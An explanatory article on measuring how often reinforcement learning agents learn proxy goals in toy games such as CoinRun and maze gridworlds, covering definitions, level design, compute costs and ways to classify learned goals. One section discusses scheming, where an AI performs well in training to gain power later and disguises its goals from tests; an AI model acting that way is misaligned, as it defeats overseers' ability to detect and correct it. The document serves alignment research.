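# Measuring how often training selects proxy goals in toy environments, and what the frequencies say about scheming

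## What a proxy goal is and why anyone would count them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. An agent can do very well in training while pursuing a goal other than the one its designer rewarded, and this other goal is called a proxy goal. Researchers have built small games in which they can provoke this on purpose, so they can train many agents and count how many learn a proxy goal.

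The usual example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. A program generates a different layout for each level. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode (one attempt at one level). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. When the coin was then placed at random spots within reach, the agents mostly ignored it and made their way competently to the end of the level.

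The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels on the screen. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and in this literature a goal is a reward function. The intended goal is the one the designer trains on and wants the agent to pursue everywhere, which in CoinRun is getting to the coin. The proxy goal is a different reward function, which in CoinRun is getting to the right-hand end of the level. Pursuing it earns nearly the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, but not in some other situations.

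Training also involves chance. Random numbers set the network's initial weights and determine which levels the agent trains on, and a number called the seed fixes those random numbers. A training run is one agent's training from start to finish with one seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed may produce agents with different goals.

An agent can have a proxy goal in this sense without wanting anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, and they leave open whether anything inside the system represents that goal.

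### Incompetence and badly written rewards

The CoinRun agent shows goal misgeneralization, which means that it stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there. Many agents fail in new situations without coherently pursuing any goal, and Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

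Getting stuck is a failure of capability and does fairly little harm, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1. Following the wrong bot is goal misgeneralization, and the agent that did this scored well below zero because it was good at following.

The distinction between pursuing the wrong goal and lacking an ability is less clear than this example suggests. Langosco and colleagues write that a CoinRun agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which sounds like a lack of ability. Under their formal definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could achieve that goal with a little extra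 training or prompting. On that stricter definition, a CoinRun agent counts only if it could quickly learn to fetch the displaced coin.

A badly written reward, which researchers call reward misspecification, is a different problem, though it can produce the same behavior. Suppose the designer of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand wall, as a stand-in for the coin. The trained agent would still run past a displaced coin, but it would get full reward for doing so. In the actual experiment the reward was correct throughout, and the agent that ran past the coin scored poorly on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already drawn a similar distinction between outer alignment, the match between the training objective and what people want, and inner alignment, the match between the training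 objective and the one the trained system ends up with.

### When it can happen, and why that does not settle the matter

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because an agent that sees little variety tends to memorize a sequence of moves that fails when anything changes. Second, there has to be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but stops correlating with it later. Without the correlation in training, an agent pursuing the proxy would not have earned high reward.

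They call both conditions weak, and that seems right. Almost any realistic task needs varied training, and complicated environments contain many proxies. But the conditions don't determine which goal the agent learns. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right-hand end collect the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this point precise. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly in it and still fall short on the intended goal by more than some amount C. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there can't penalize pursuing the proxy well. The share of training levels that are distinguishing is α (alpha),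 which is zero when the coin is always at the right-hand end.

If the total reward from an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training does not reach the best possible score exactly. If it stops within ε of that score and α ≤ ε, training may return the agent that pursues the proxy. With one distinguishing level in a hundred, this agent loses at most 0.01 on average, which is easy to miss. If it is then moved to a setting where a share β of the levels is distinguishing, its average shortfall can exceed βC.

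This proves that such an agent exists among the acceptable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Without a model of inductive bias, the proof can't be used to predict how often misgeneralization happens, such as in three runs out of ten. Shah and colleagues likewise note that two settings of a network's parameters may both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, and that which one training produces depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights.

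Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features, or on features the network already favours, or when it yields reward more often than the intended goal does. They compare this to human evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about maximizing the number of their descendants. In CoinRun, running right looks easier to learn than finding coins, but that judgement is made knowing the result, and it is not quantified.

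Measuring how often training selects a proxy goal requires training agents and observing what they do. "How often" can mean two things. The episode-level rate is the share of test episodes in which one trained agent pursues the proxy. The run-level frequency is the share of training runs whose agent the researchers classify as pursuing the proxy. If ten agents each pursue the proxy in half their episodes, and in another group of ten, five always pursue it and five never do, the average over episodes is the same for both groups, even though training produced quite different agents in each. Either measure can also change with α. Langosco and colleagues found the failure less common when some of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

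### Where the idea of measuring it came from

The idea predates the CoinRun result. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, rewarding the agent for reaching a door is the same as rewarding it for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail to do anything sensible. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with a narrower class of systems, networks that internally search for actions that score well on some objective. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents do this, and goal misgeneralization does not depend on it.

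Evan Hubinger, the first of those authors, soon proposed real experiments based on the thought experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). He suggested training an agent in an environment where several simple, obvious objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives diverge, to find out when models tend towards which objective. As an extension, he proposed changing the model's inductive biases or capacity to see whether the choice of proxy changes too. The loose questions at the end of his list include one about frequency, which is whether anyone could show empirically that *most* learned objectives match the training objective only on the training data.

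Hubinger most wanted to see a clear demonstration that an agent's skills can carry over to a new situation while its objective does not. In his example, an agent is trained on small mazes with a green arrow marking the exit, and is then put in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent may get lost, find the exit, or navigate the larger maze skillfully and end up at the arrow. Someone who saw only the training mazes could not say for certain whether the goal was the arrow or the exit. Hubinger guessed that models would tend towards proxies that are easy to optimize for and simple to specify in terms of the input, and he wanted experiments that could test this. He thought a physics sandbox was the environment most likely to work, but he also mentioned the video game Minecraft and gridworlds, which are simple worlds laid out in squares.

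He also saw that the exercise could become trivial. If an experimenter builds two rewards that are identical in training, it is hardly surprising when an agent generalizes according to the unintended one. This is a good reason to count how often it happens. A single agent that ends up at the arrow shows little beyond what the experimenter built into the maze, but nobody can tell from the design alone what share of agents will end up there, or how that share will change with the network or the data.

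Measuring how often agents learn a proxy can be more useful than cataloguing the proxies they learn. A complicated task has so many possible proxies that ordinary training may be almost certain to produce one of them, and in that case it helps little to know which. But if agents learn the intended goal in most runs under some conditions and in few runs under others, a proxy was not inevitable, and it is useful to know what those conditions are. Langosco and colleagues later built a version of Hubinger's maze, with a mouse and a piece of cheese, and ended their paper by asking what kinds of proxy an agent is most likely to learn.

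### Scheming, and what a forecaster would want to know

Part of the interest in proxy goals comes from a worry about AI systems far more capable than those that play CoinRun. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AI systems will scheme, meaning perform well in training as a means of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. To scheme, a system must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It also needs a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes after the period over which training assigns reward. (This period, the "episode", need not coincide with one attempt at a game.) Finally, it must conclude that scoring well now will help it or other AI systems gain power to pursue that goal later.

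An agent with a proxy goal is far from being a schemer. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to pursue anything gold because the coins it was rewarded for collecting were the only gold things in training. If it is offered gold cupcakes that are easier to get, it takes them and loses reward. A schemer, one of several kinds of model that Carlsmith thinks training might produce, would know that training rewards collecting coins and would collect them for as long as that served its later plans. The right change to the environment, such as adding gold cupcakes, therefore exposes the misgeneralizing agent but may not expose the schemer.

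Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human system trained by standard methods, but he admits that this is a gut estimate with no quantitative model behind it. A firmer forecast could break the question into steps and measure some of them. One of Carlsmith's routes to scheming begins when training instils a goal that merely correlates with reward. If that goal also reaches beyond the episode, the system may start to behave as training rewards in order to serve the goal, once it understands its situation. How often training selects an unintended goal when the intended one would have fitted just as well therefore looks like an input to the forecast. We cannot work out that frequency by reasoning from reward alone. In *The behavioral selection model*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, rival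 predictions about what will motivate AI systems all rest on the argument that a system with the predicted motivation would behave in ways that earn high reward. Yet according to a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motivations. Simple agents are also useful to study because they do not know they are in training and so have no reason to disguise their goals. Carlsmith suggests adapting the experiments of Langosco, Shah and their colleagues by training such agents on episodes of different lengths and measuring how far ahead their goals extend.

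## Building an environment in which the goal and the proxy can be pulled apart

To count how often training selects a proxy, a researcher needs a game that can generate both distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels, each in many different layouts. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example of training without that variety. It uses DistShift, a small gridworld in which the target square and the lava stay in the same place throughout training. When the target or the lava was moved, the agent got stuck. This is a failure of capability and shouldn't be counted, although the paper presents it as goal misgeneralization.

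### The kind of proxy

In CoinRun, the goal is to get the coin and the proxy is to run right. Researchers can easily test which one an agent pursues by moving the coin. But the agent has to learn to run right in either case, so the proxy takes almost no extra learning. Even if agents often pursue the proxy in CoinRun, that result may not carry over to tasks where the proxy takes as much learning as the goal. Agents also run into some of the moved coins by accident, which makes it harder to count how often they pursue the proxy.

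A location in a maze is a somewhat cleaner proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar game, Cheese in the Corner, which uses the top left corner. Because walls prevent the mouse from getting there by moving in one direction, a mouse that reliably reaches the corner of unfamiliar mazes must be able to navigate. This design can't show how a network chooses between two objects it sees, because the corner is a place rather than an object.

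To separate the goal from the proxy, Langosco and colleagues used two features of one object, its colour and its shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. Position could not guide the agent, so it had to go by colour or shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 test episodes, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

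Nothing in that training makes shape the right answer, though. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines, so the 89 per cent is better read as a preference than as a failure rate. The preference may also depend on the objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach targets that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. In their mazes shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result, so a single pair of objects is weak evidence about colour and shape in general.

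Cheese on a Dish, another game by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, uses a second object, the dish, as the proxy. The cheese and the dish share a square in ordinary levels and occupy different squares in distinguishing ones. Only the cheese earns reward, so the intended goal is clear. Touching either object ends the episode, so the mouse can't collect both.

Nothing obvious in this game would bias a network toward the dish, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a bias into the input. The agent receives the maze as a stack of 15 by 15 grids of zeros and ones, with separate grids for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. They gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones to encourage the agent to pursue the dish. When they gave the dish only one grid, all their training methods were somewhat robust to misgeneralization, even when distinguishing levels were rare. The share of agents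 that pursue the dish therefore depends partly on how many grids the designers give the dish. This makes the game a poor source of absolute frequencies, but useful for studying how much a known bias in the input shifts them.

In Keys and Chests, the proxy is a step toward the goal. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents where chests were twice as common as keys, which made collecting every key a good strategy, and then tested them with the proportions reversed. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys and Chests is the only one of these games in which the agent needs the proxy to earn any reward, so it can show a means turning into something the agent pursues for its own sake. But an agent with the intended goal also collects keys. It differs only in degree from an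 agent that values keys for themselves, so no single event in an episode reveals which goal an agent has.

### Sorting levels and mixing them

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the two classes of level in terms of expected return. Write R for the intended goal, P for the proxy, θ for a level and π for a policy. The policy's expected return under the intended goal is

V_R(π, θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

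where E stands for the average over chance events and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that R assigns at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. It is 0.999 in their experiments, so cheese that the mouse reaches on its d-th move is worth 0.999 to the power d − 1. V_P is the same sum with the proxy's rewards.

Let Best_R(θ) be the set of policies that achieve the highest possible V_R in the level, and Best_P(θ) the set that achieve the highest possible V_P. The level is non-distinguishing if

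Best_P(θ) ⊆ Best_R(θ),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The level is C-distinguishing if

some π in Best_P(θ) has V_R(π, θ) < max V_R − C,

where max V_R is the best return that any policy can get in that level. If C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. If C is larger, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there costs something but no more than C.

One bad policy in Best_P(θ) is enough to make a level distinguishing, even if other policies that are perfect for the proxy also collect the cheese. The paper's full term is therefore "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

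The definition also treats the two goals differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter, symmetric condition, under which two goals are ambiguous in an environment only if they have the same set of optimal policies. Suppose walls cut the mouse off from the cheese but not from the corner. Every policy then earns 0 under the intended goal, so every policy is optimal for it, but only some are optimal for the proxy, so the symmetric condition fails. The level is still non-distinguishing under the first definition, because training there can't penalize a mouse for going to the corner. The asymmetric definition seems better for counting proxies, because it depends only on whether training ever gives the agent a reason to drop the proxy.

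To control how often this happens, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two level generators for each game, one for each class, and mixed them:

training levels = (1 − α) × ordinary levels + α × distinguishing levels.

Each new training level comes from the distinguishing generator with probability α. The values of α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison, and every agent was tested only on levels from the distinguishing generator.

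When α is very small, only a handful of training levels come from the distinguishing generator. A run's 200 million steps are divided among 256 parallel copies of the game, and each copy collects experience in batches of 128 steps. If every copy gets a new level for each batch, the agent sees about 1.56 million levels in total. About 1,600 of them come from the distinguishing generator at α = 0.001, and only about 16 at α = 0.00001.

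α also leaves open how different the distinguishing levels are. The cheese might turn up anywhere in the maze, or only within a few squares of the corner, and both Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated the size of that region as something to vary separately.

### Two mazes classified by hand

Under the rules of Cheese in the Corner, one possible level is a room of three by three squares with no inner walls. The mouse starts at the bottom right, and the cheese is two moves away at the top right. A mouse that goes left along the bottom and then up reaches the top left corner in four moves, the fewest possible, which is the best result for the proxy. If it then pushes against the wall until the episode ends, it never gets the cheese, so its return under the intended goal is 0, when 0.999 was available. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for every C below 0.999.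 If the cheese were in the top left corner instead, every shortest route to the corner would also be a shortest route to the cheese, and the level would be non-distinguishing.

One level is a corridor of four squares, with the top left corner at one end, the mouse at the other, and the cheese on the square next to the mouse. The only way to the corner passes over the cheese, and in Cheese in the Corner the episode ends as soon as the mouse gets the cheese, so the mouse can't reach the corner. Every policy therefore earns 0 under the proxy and ties for best, including one that pushes against the wall until time runs out. That policy also earns 0 under the intended goal, while stepping onto the cheese earns 1, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 1. If the episode continued after the mouse got the cheese, the level would be non-distinguishing, because the mouse would have to collect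 the cheese on its way to the corner.

If the episode continued after the mouse collected the cheese, the corridor would become non-distinguishing. The best policy for the proxy would then be to walk straight down the corridor, which collects the cheese on the first move, as the intended goal requires. A similar layout in an open room can still be distinguishing. If the cheese is in the middle of the three-by-three room and the mouse is at the bottom right, four of the six shortest routes to the corner cross the cheese and two go round the edge. A mouse on either of those two routes misses the cheese, so the level is distinguishing whether or not the episode ends when the cheese is collected.

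To measure how many distinguishing levels an agent trains on, Abdel Sadek and colleagues check whether the cheese is away from the corner rather than applying this reasoning to each level. This is close to correct, but their generators place walls at random, and the walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 per cent of ordinary levels and 7 per cent of levels with displaced cheese. The rate is higher in ordinary levels because walls can block off a corner more easily. The agent learns nothing about the two goals from unsolvable levels. At a nominal α of 0.1, about 9.3 per cent of all levels are solvable with the cheese displaced, and they make up about 11 per cent of solvable levels. The error is small compared with the experiment's tenfold steps in α, but it would matter for comparing exact thresholds between games.

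### What a training run costs

Researchers can estimate a run-level frequency more precisely if they can do more training runs. CoinRun and the original mazes come from Procgen, OpenAI's collection of procedurally generated arcade games, in which the agent learns from pixels. Langosco and colleagues trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and each run took about 30 hours on a V100 graphics processor, so a hundred runs would take about 3,000 processor-hours.

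One way to reduce the compute per run is to make the task smaller. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, fixed the maze size at 5 by 5 squares, whereas the original mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. Their agents needed only 10 million steps, and a run took about 40 GPU minutes, compared with the 40 GPU hours they report for the original maze. This let them train more than 1,000 agents.

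Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the number of steps high but made each step faster. They wrote their gridworlds in JAX, a Python library that can run both the game and the training on the graphics processor. An ordinary training run of 200 million steps took about 40 minutes on an A100, a newer processor than the V100. The original runs processed roughly 1,900 steps a second, the 5 by 5 maze about 4,200, and the JAX gridworlds about 83,000. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, and some from using small grids of zeros and ones, which take less computation to process than an image.

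Newer suites extend this approach to richer games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games in JAX so that researchers can move objects, change rules or alter rewards with a few lines of code, and it lists goal misgeneralization among the problems it aims to help diagnose. It also argues that Atari games are free of the experimenter's bias, because professional developers designed them for human players. This would answer Hubinger's worry that a planted proxy makes the result trivial. But nobody has a list of the proxies in an Atari game, so nobody can say what share of its ordinary levels is distinguishing. Delfosse and colleagues train agents on the unmodified games and measure how much the score changes on modified ones, but the score can fall either because the agent pursues a proxy or because it is confused.

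| Environment | What the agent sees | Steps per run | GPU time per run | GPU time for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, Langosco and colleagues | image | 200 million | about 30 hours (V100) | about 3,000 hours |
| 5 by 5 maze, Ramanauskas and Şimşek | image | 10 million | about 40 minutes | about 67 hours |
| Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | grids of zeros and ones | 200 million | about 40 minutes (A100) | about 67 hours |
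| Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | grids of zeros and ones | 400 million | about 60 minutes (A100) | about 100 hours |
| Atari games in JAX, Delfosse and colleagues | image | 100 million | under 60 minutes (A100) | under 100 hours |
| Atari games in JAX, Delfosse and colleagues | positions and other properties of objects | 100 million | under 17 minutes (A100) | under 29 hours |

Even faster simulators would probably not lower these costs much. The Atari games in JAX can run at a million steps a second or more, so 100 million steps take under two minutes to simulate, and most of the hour must be spent on the neural network. *JaxARC* (Aadam, Verma and Abdel-Mottaleb, 2026) reports a peak of 790 million steps a second for abstract puzzles on coloured grids, but an agent with a sizeable network couldn't learn at that rate. Several older JAX gridworlds offer navigation tasks, including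 XLand-MiniGrid and NAVIX, a version of the MiniGrid collection, which includes DistShift. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for training agents across different suites, cites both. To count proxies in these gridworlds, a researcher would still have to write separate generators for ordinary and distinguishing levels.

Shorter runs save money too, but an agent has to become competent before it can misgeneralize a goal. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), a study of how well agents generalize, trained 3,000 CoinRun agents, each on 20 levels for 150,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues trained for more than a thousand times as many steps, with far more variety. Many of the 3,000 agents may have no robust skills that transfer to a new level, so a count of their goals would mean little.

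In a harder game, too, failures can reflect a lack of skill rather than a proxy goal. *Agentick* (2026) is a set of 37 generated tasks, including puzzles with keys and doors, for scoring both language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Agents trained with PPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments here, averaged 61 per cent success at the easiest setting and 10 per cent at the hardest. If a researcher planted a proxy at the hardest setting, most of the failures they counted would come from agents that couldn't do the task.

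### Faults that spoil a count

Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the colour-and-shape maze partly because they had found several flaws in it, the most serious being that the agent often couldn't see the objects. Procgen draws a maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, which leaves each square in the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

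An agent that goes to the gem when the line has vanished hasn't chosen between them. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently at those rates, it will end up at the gem in about 65 per cent of episodes. Langosco and colleagues measured 89 per cent, so the preference was probably real, but the figure should be compared with 65 per cent rather than 50. The fault also affected training. An agent whose target is often invisible may learn a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, that has nothing to do with colour or shape.

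The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow, so the agent wasn't choosing between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours, with the red, green and blue values each set to either zero or the maximum. They found that the background textures made objects of some colours easier to pick out, so in later experiments they replaced the textures with plain black. This helped them trace the apparent preference for colour to the colour channel each agent had learned to use to detect its target.

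In some mazes, the agent also had no real choice, because one object stood in the only passage to the other and the agent had to touch it first whatever it was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues excluded these episodes from their percentage. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead changed the maze generator to make no dead ends, so there is always a way round. This seems preferable when testing hundreds of agents, because nobody has to judge individual episodes.

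The gridworlds in JAX avoid the problems with images. Each kind of object has its own grid, so nothing can shrink out of sight or come out in the wrong shade. But whatever the graphics, the agent may still have learned a proxy the designer never thought of. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" predict the same behaviour in both ordinary levels and the usual test levels. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right" and rules out a policy of stopping at the wall. The researchers had to suspect the wall before they could design this test, and a count that assumes only two possible goals will misclassify agents with a third.

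Keys and Chests produced a proxy that would have been hard to foresee. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent has already collected. Some agents occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those displayed keys while a chest remained unopened. The agent sees the display and the maze in the same image, so anything drawn in the display can become a target.

The levels in Keys and Chests are also hard to classify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify them by the numbers of keys and chests and ignore the layout. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. But in an ordinary level, a mouse that values keys for their own sake may pick them up a little earlier than is ideal, so the level slightly penalizes the proxy. In a distinguishing level, all the keys may lie on the shortest route past the chests, and then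 collecting them all doesn't lower the mouse's return. α is therefore only approximate in this game. An exact classification would be laborious, because they compare 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests just to find the best possible return in one level.

Even when a level is correctly classified as distinguishing, the penalty for following the proxy can be small. With a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 30 steps to pick up useless keys lowers the value of the next chest by about 3 per cent. The mouse loses much more if it is still collecting keys when the episode ends after 128 steps. Distinguishing levels can therefore differ widely in how strongly they discourage the proxy, and the same α may produce a much weaker correction in Keys and Chests than in Cheese in the Corner, where a mouse that stays in the corner loses the whole reward.

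## Deciding which goal a trained agent has learned

After training, a researcher has to decide whether to count the agent as pursuing the intended goal or the proxy. The network's weights contain no label for the goal, so researchers mostly infer it from behaviour. They check that the agent is competent, test it on unseen levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, record whether it reaches the goal or the proxy first, and adjust the counts for cases where it reached one by accident.

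### Checking competence

Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave every agent the same 1,000 unseen mazes, each with two objects. For each agent, they plotted how often it reached one object before the other against the average length of its episodes. Reaching either object ended the episode, so a short episode meant the agent could find its way to an object, whichever it preferred. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random took 96. If an agent's average is close to 96, its choices are weak evidence of its goal.

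The average number of steps can mislead. An agent that solves 60 per cent of its mazes in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest until time runs out at 500 steps averages about 200. That looks worse than random, although the agent's typical episode is perfect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they rarely saw this.

Episode length doesn't work as a measure in Cheese in the Corner, because reaching the corner doesn't end the episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead measured each agent's ordinary reward in non-distinguishing levels and how much it would have earned in 256 distinguishing levels if the proxy had been rewarded. They never trained on the proxy reward. A mouse that was confused by displaced cheese could also do well in the ordinary levels, but it wouldn't reliably reach the corner in the distinguishing ones. The agents did well in the ordinary levels, and their proxy scores in the distinguishing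 levels were a mirror image of their true scores there, which suggests that pursuit of the proxy explains most of the lost reward.

Some episodes end with the agent reaching neither object. Brown and Young record these separately, and the proxy rate depends on whether a researcher includes them. If an agent reaches the proxy in 50 of 100 episodes, the goal in 30 and neither in 20, its proxy rate is 62.5 per cent when these episodes are excluded and 50 per cent when they are included.

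### Correcting for accidents

An agent on its way to one object may step on the other. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes with the yellow line it usually targets and an object it couldn't see. It stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first in 80 per cent of episodes as a full preference for it.

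The same figures give a correction for agents in between. Suppose an agent pursues the gem in a share w of its episodes and the line in the rest. It reaches the gem first in 80 per cent of the episodes in which it pursues the gem, and by accident in 20 per cent of the others. The share p of episodes in which it reaches the gem first is then

p = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w,

and so

w = (p − 0.2) / 0.6.

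An agent that reaches the gem first in 65 per cent of episodes has p = 0.65, which gives w = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. It pursues the gem in about three quarters of its episodes, somewhat more than the raw 65 per cent.

This assumes that an agent heading for the gem hits the line as often as an agent heading for the line hits the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured only the second rate. If the first were 10 per cent rather than 20, the same p would give w = 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64. The correction also magnifies noise. With 1,000 test mazes, the standard error of p is about 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for w.

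Accidents are much more common in CoinRun, because an agent running to the right-hand end passes through most of the level anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins, where it got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time, so the trained agent's score alone doesn't show that it usually pursued the coin.

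With so many levels, chance can't explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. When they watched it play to check, it didn't seek out the coin, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. An agent they had retrained with their own proprietary method did turn back for coins, but it still got only 71.70 per cent. The useful range on this test is therefore roughly 55 to 72 per cent, and a score of 59 is near the bottom.

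Armstrong and colleagues needed to watch the episodes because the baseline agent differs from the trained agent in both skill and goal. An invisible coin avoids this problem if the same trained agent plays with the coin visible and with it invisible, since its skill affects both results. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignores the coin would get it. Their agents missed the displaced coin less often than this baseline implied, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so they may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that the two studies' scores differ considerably because the studies used different baselines, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly.

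### Agents and devices

These tests need a short list of candidate goals, usually two. Langosco and colleagues also tried a more general test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system is either an agent in a narrow sense, which acts to achieve some goal, or a device, which follows a fixed rule that maps its observations to actions.

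Write τ for the path that the system took. The probability of that path under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum runs over all candidate reward functions R, and the second over all candidate devices d. The term p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would take the path τ, and η(R) is the weight the researcher gives R before seeing any behaviour. The terms for devices work the same way. In the definition of goal misgeneralization, a policy behaves more like an agent than a device if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its paths in the new environment. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of R given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R), so the goal that fits best is the R for which this product is largest.

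The test used a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. Each accessible square was a candidate goal, and so was the marked goal, wherever it was. All candidates had equal weight. The calculation assumed that a system pursuing a goal sometimes moves at random, and it averaged over all possible rates of random moves. The devices could observe only whether the next square in the direction of travel was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

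| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path is random until it meets the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means that the explanation makes the path more likely. For the path to the goal's old position, the difference is 15.9, so with natural logarithms the path is about 8 million times (e^15.9) as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The mostly random path is slightly more likely under the device explanation. The test therefore separates goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, as it should. But it gives paths to the old and new positions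 the same probability, so the researcher still needs the reward to tell misgeneralization from success.

But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with a script rather than a trained network, for instance by taking the shortest route from a random start to the old goal position. The experiment shows that the formula gives sensible answers for clear-cut behaviour, but it does not show that the formula would correctly classify a real agent whose behaviour is messier.

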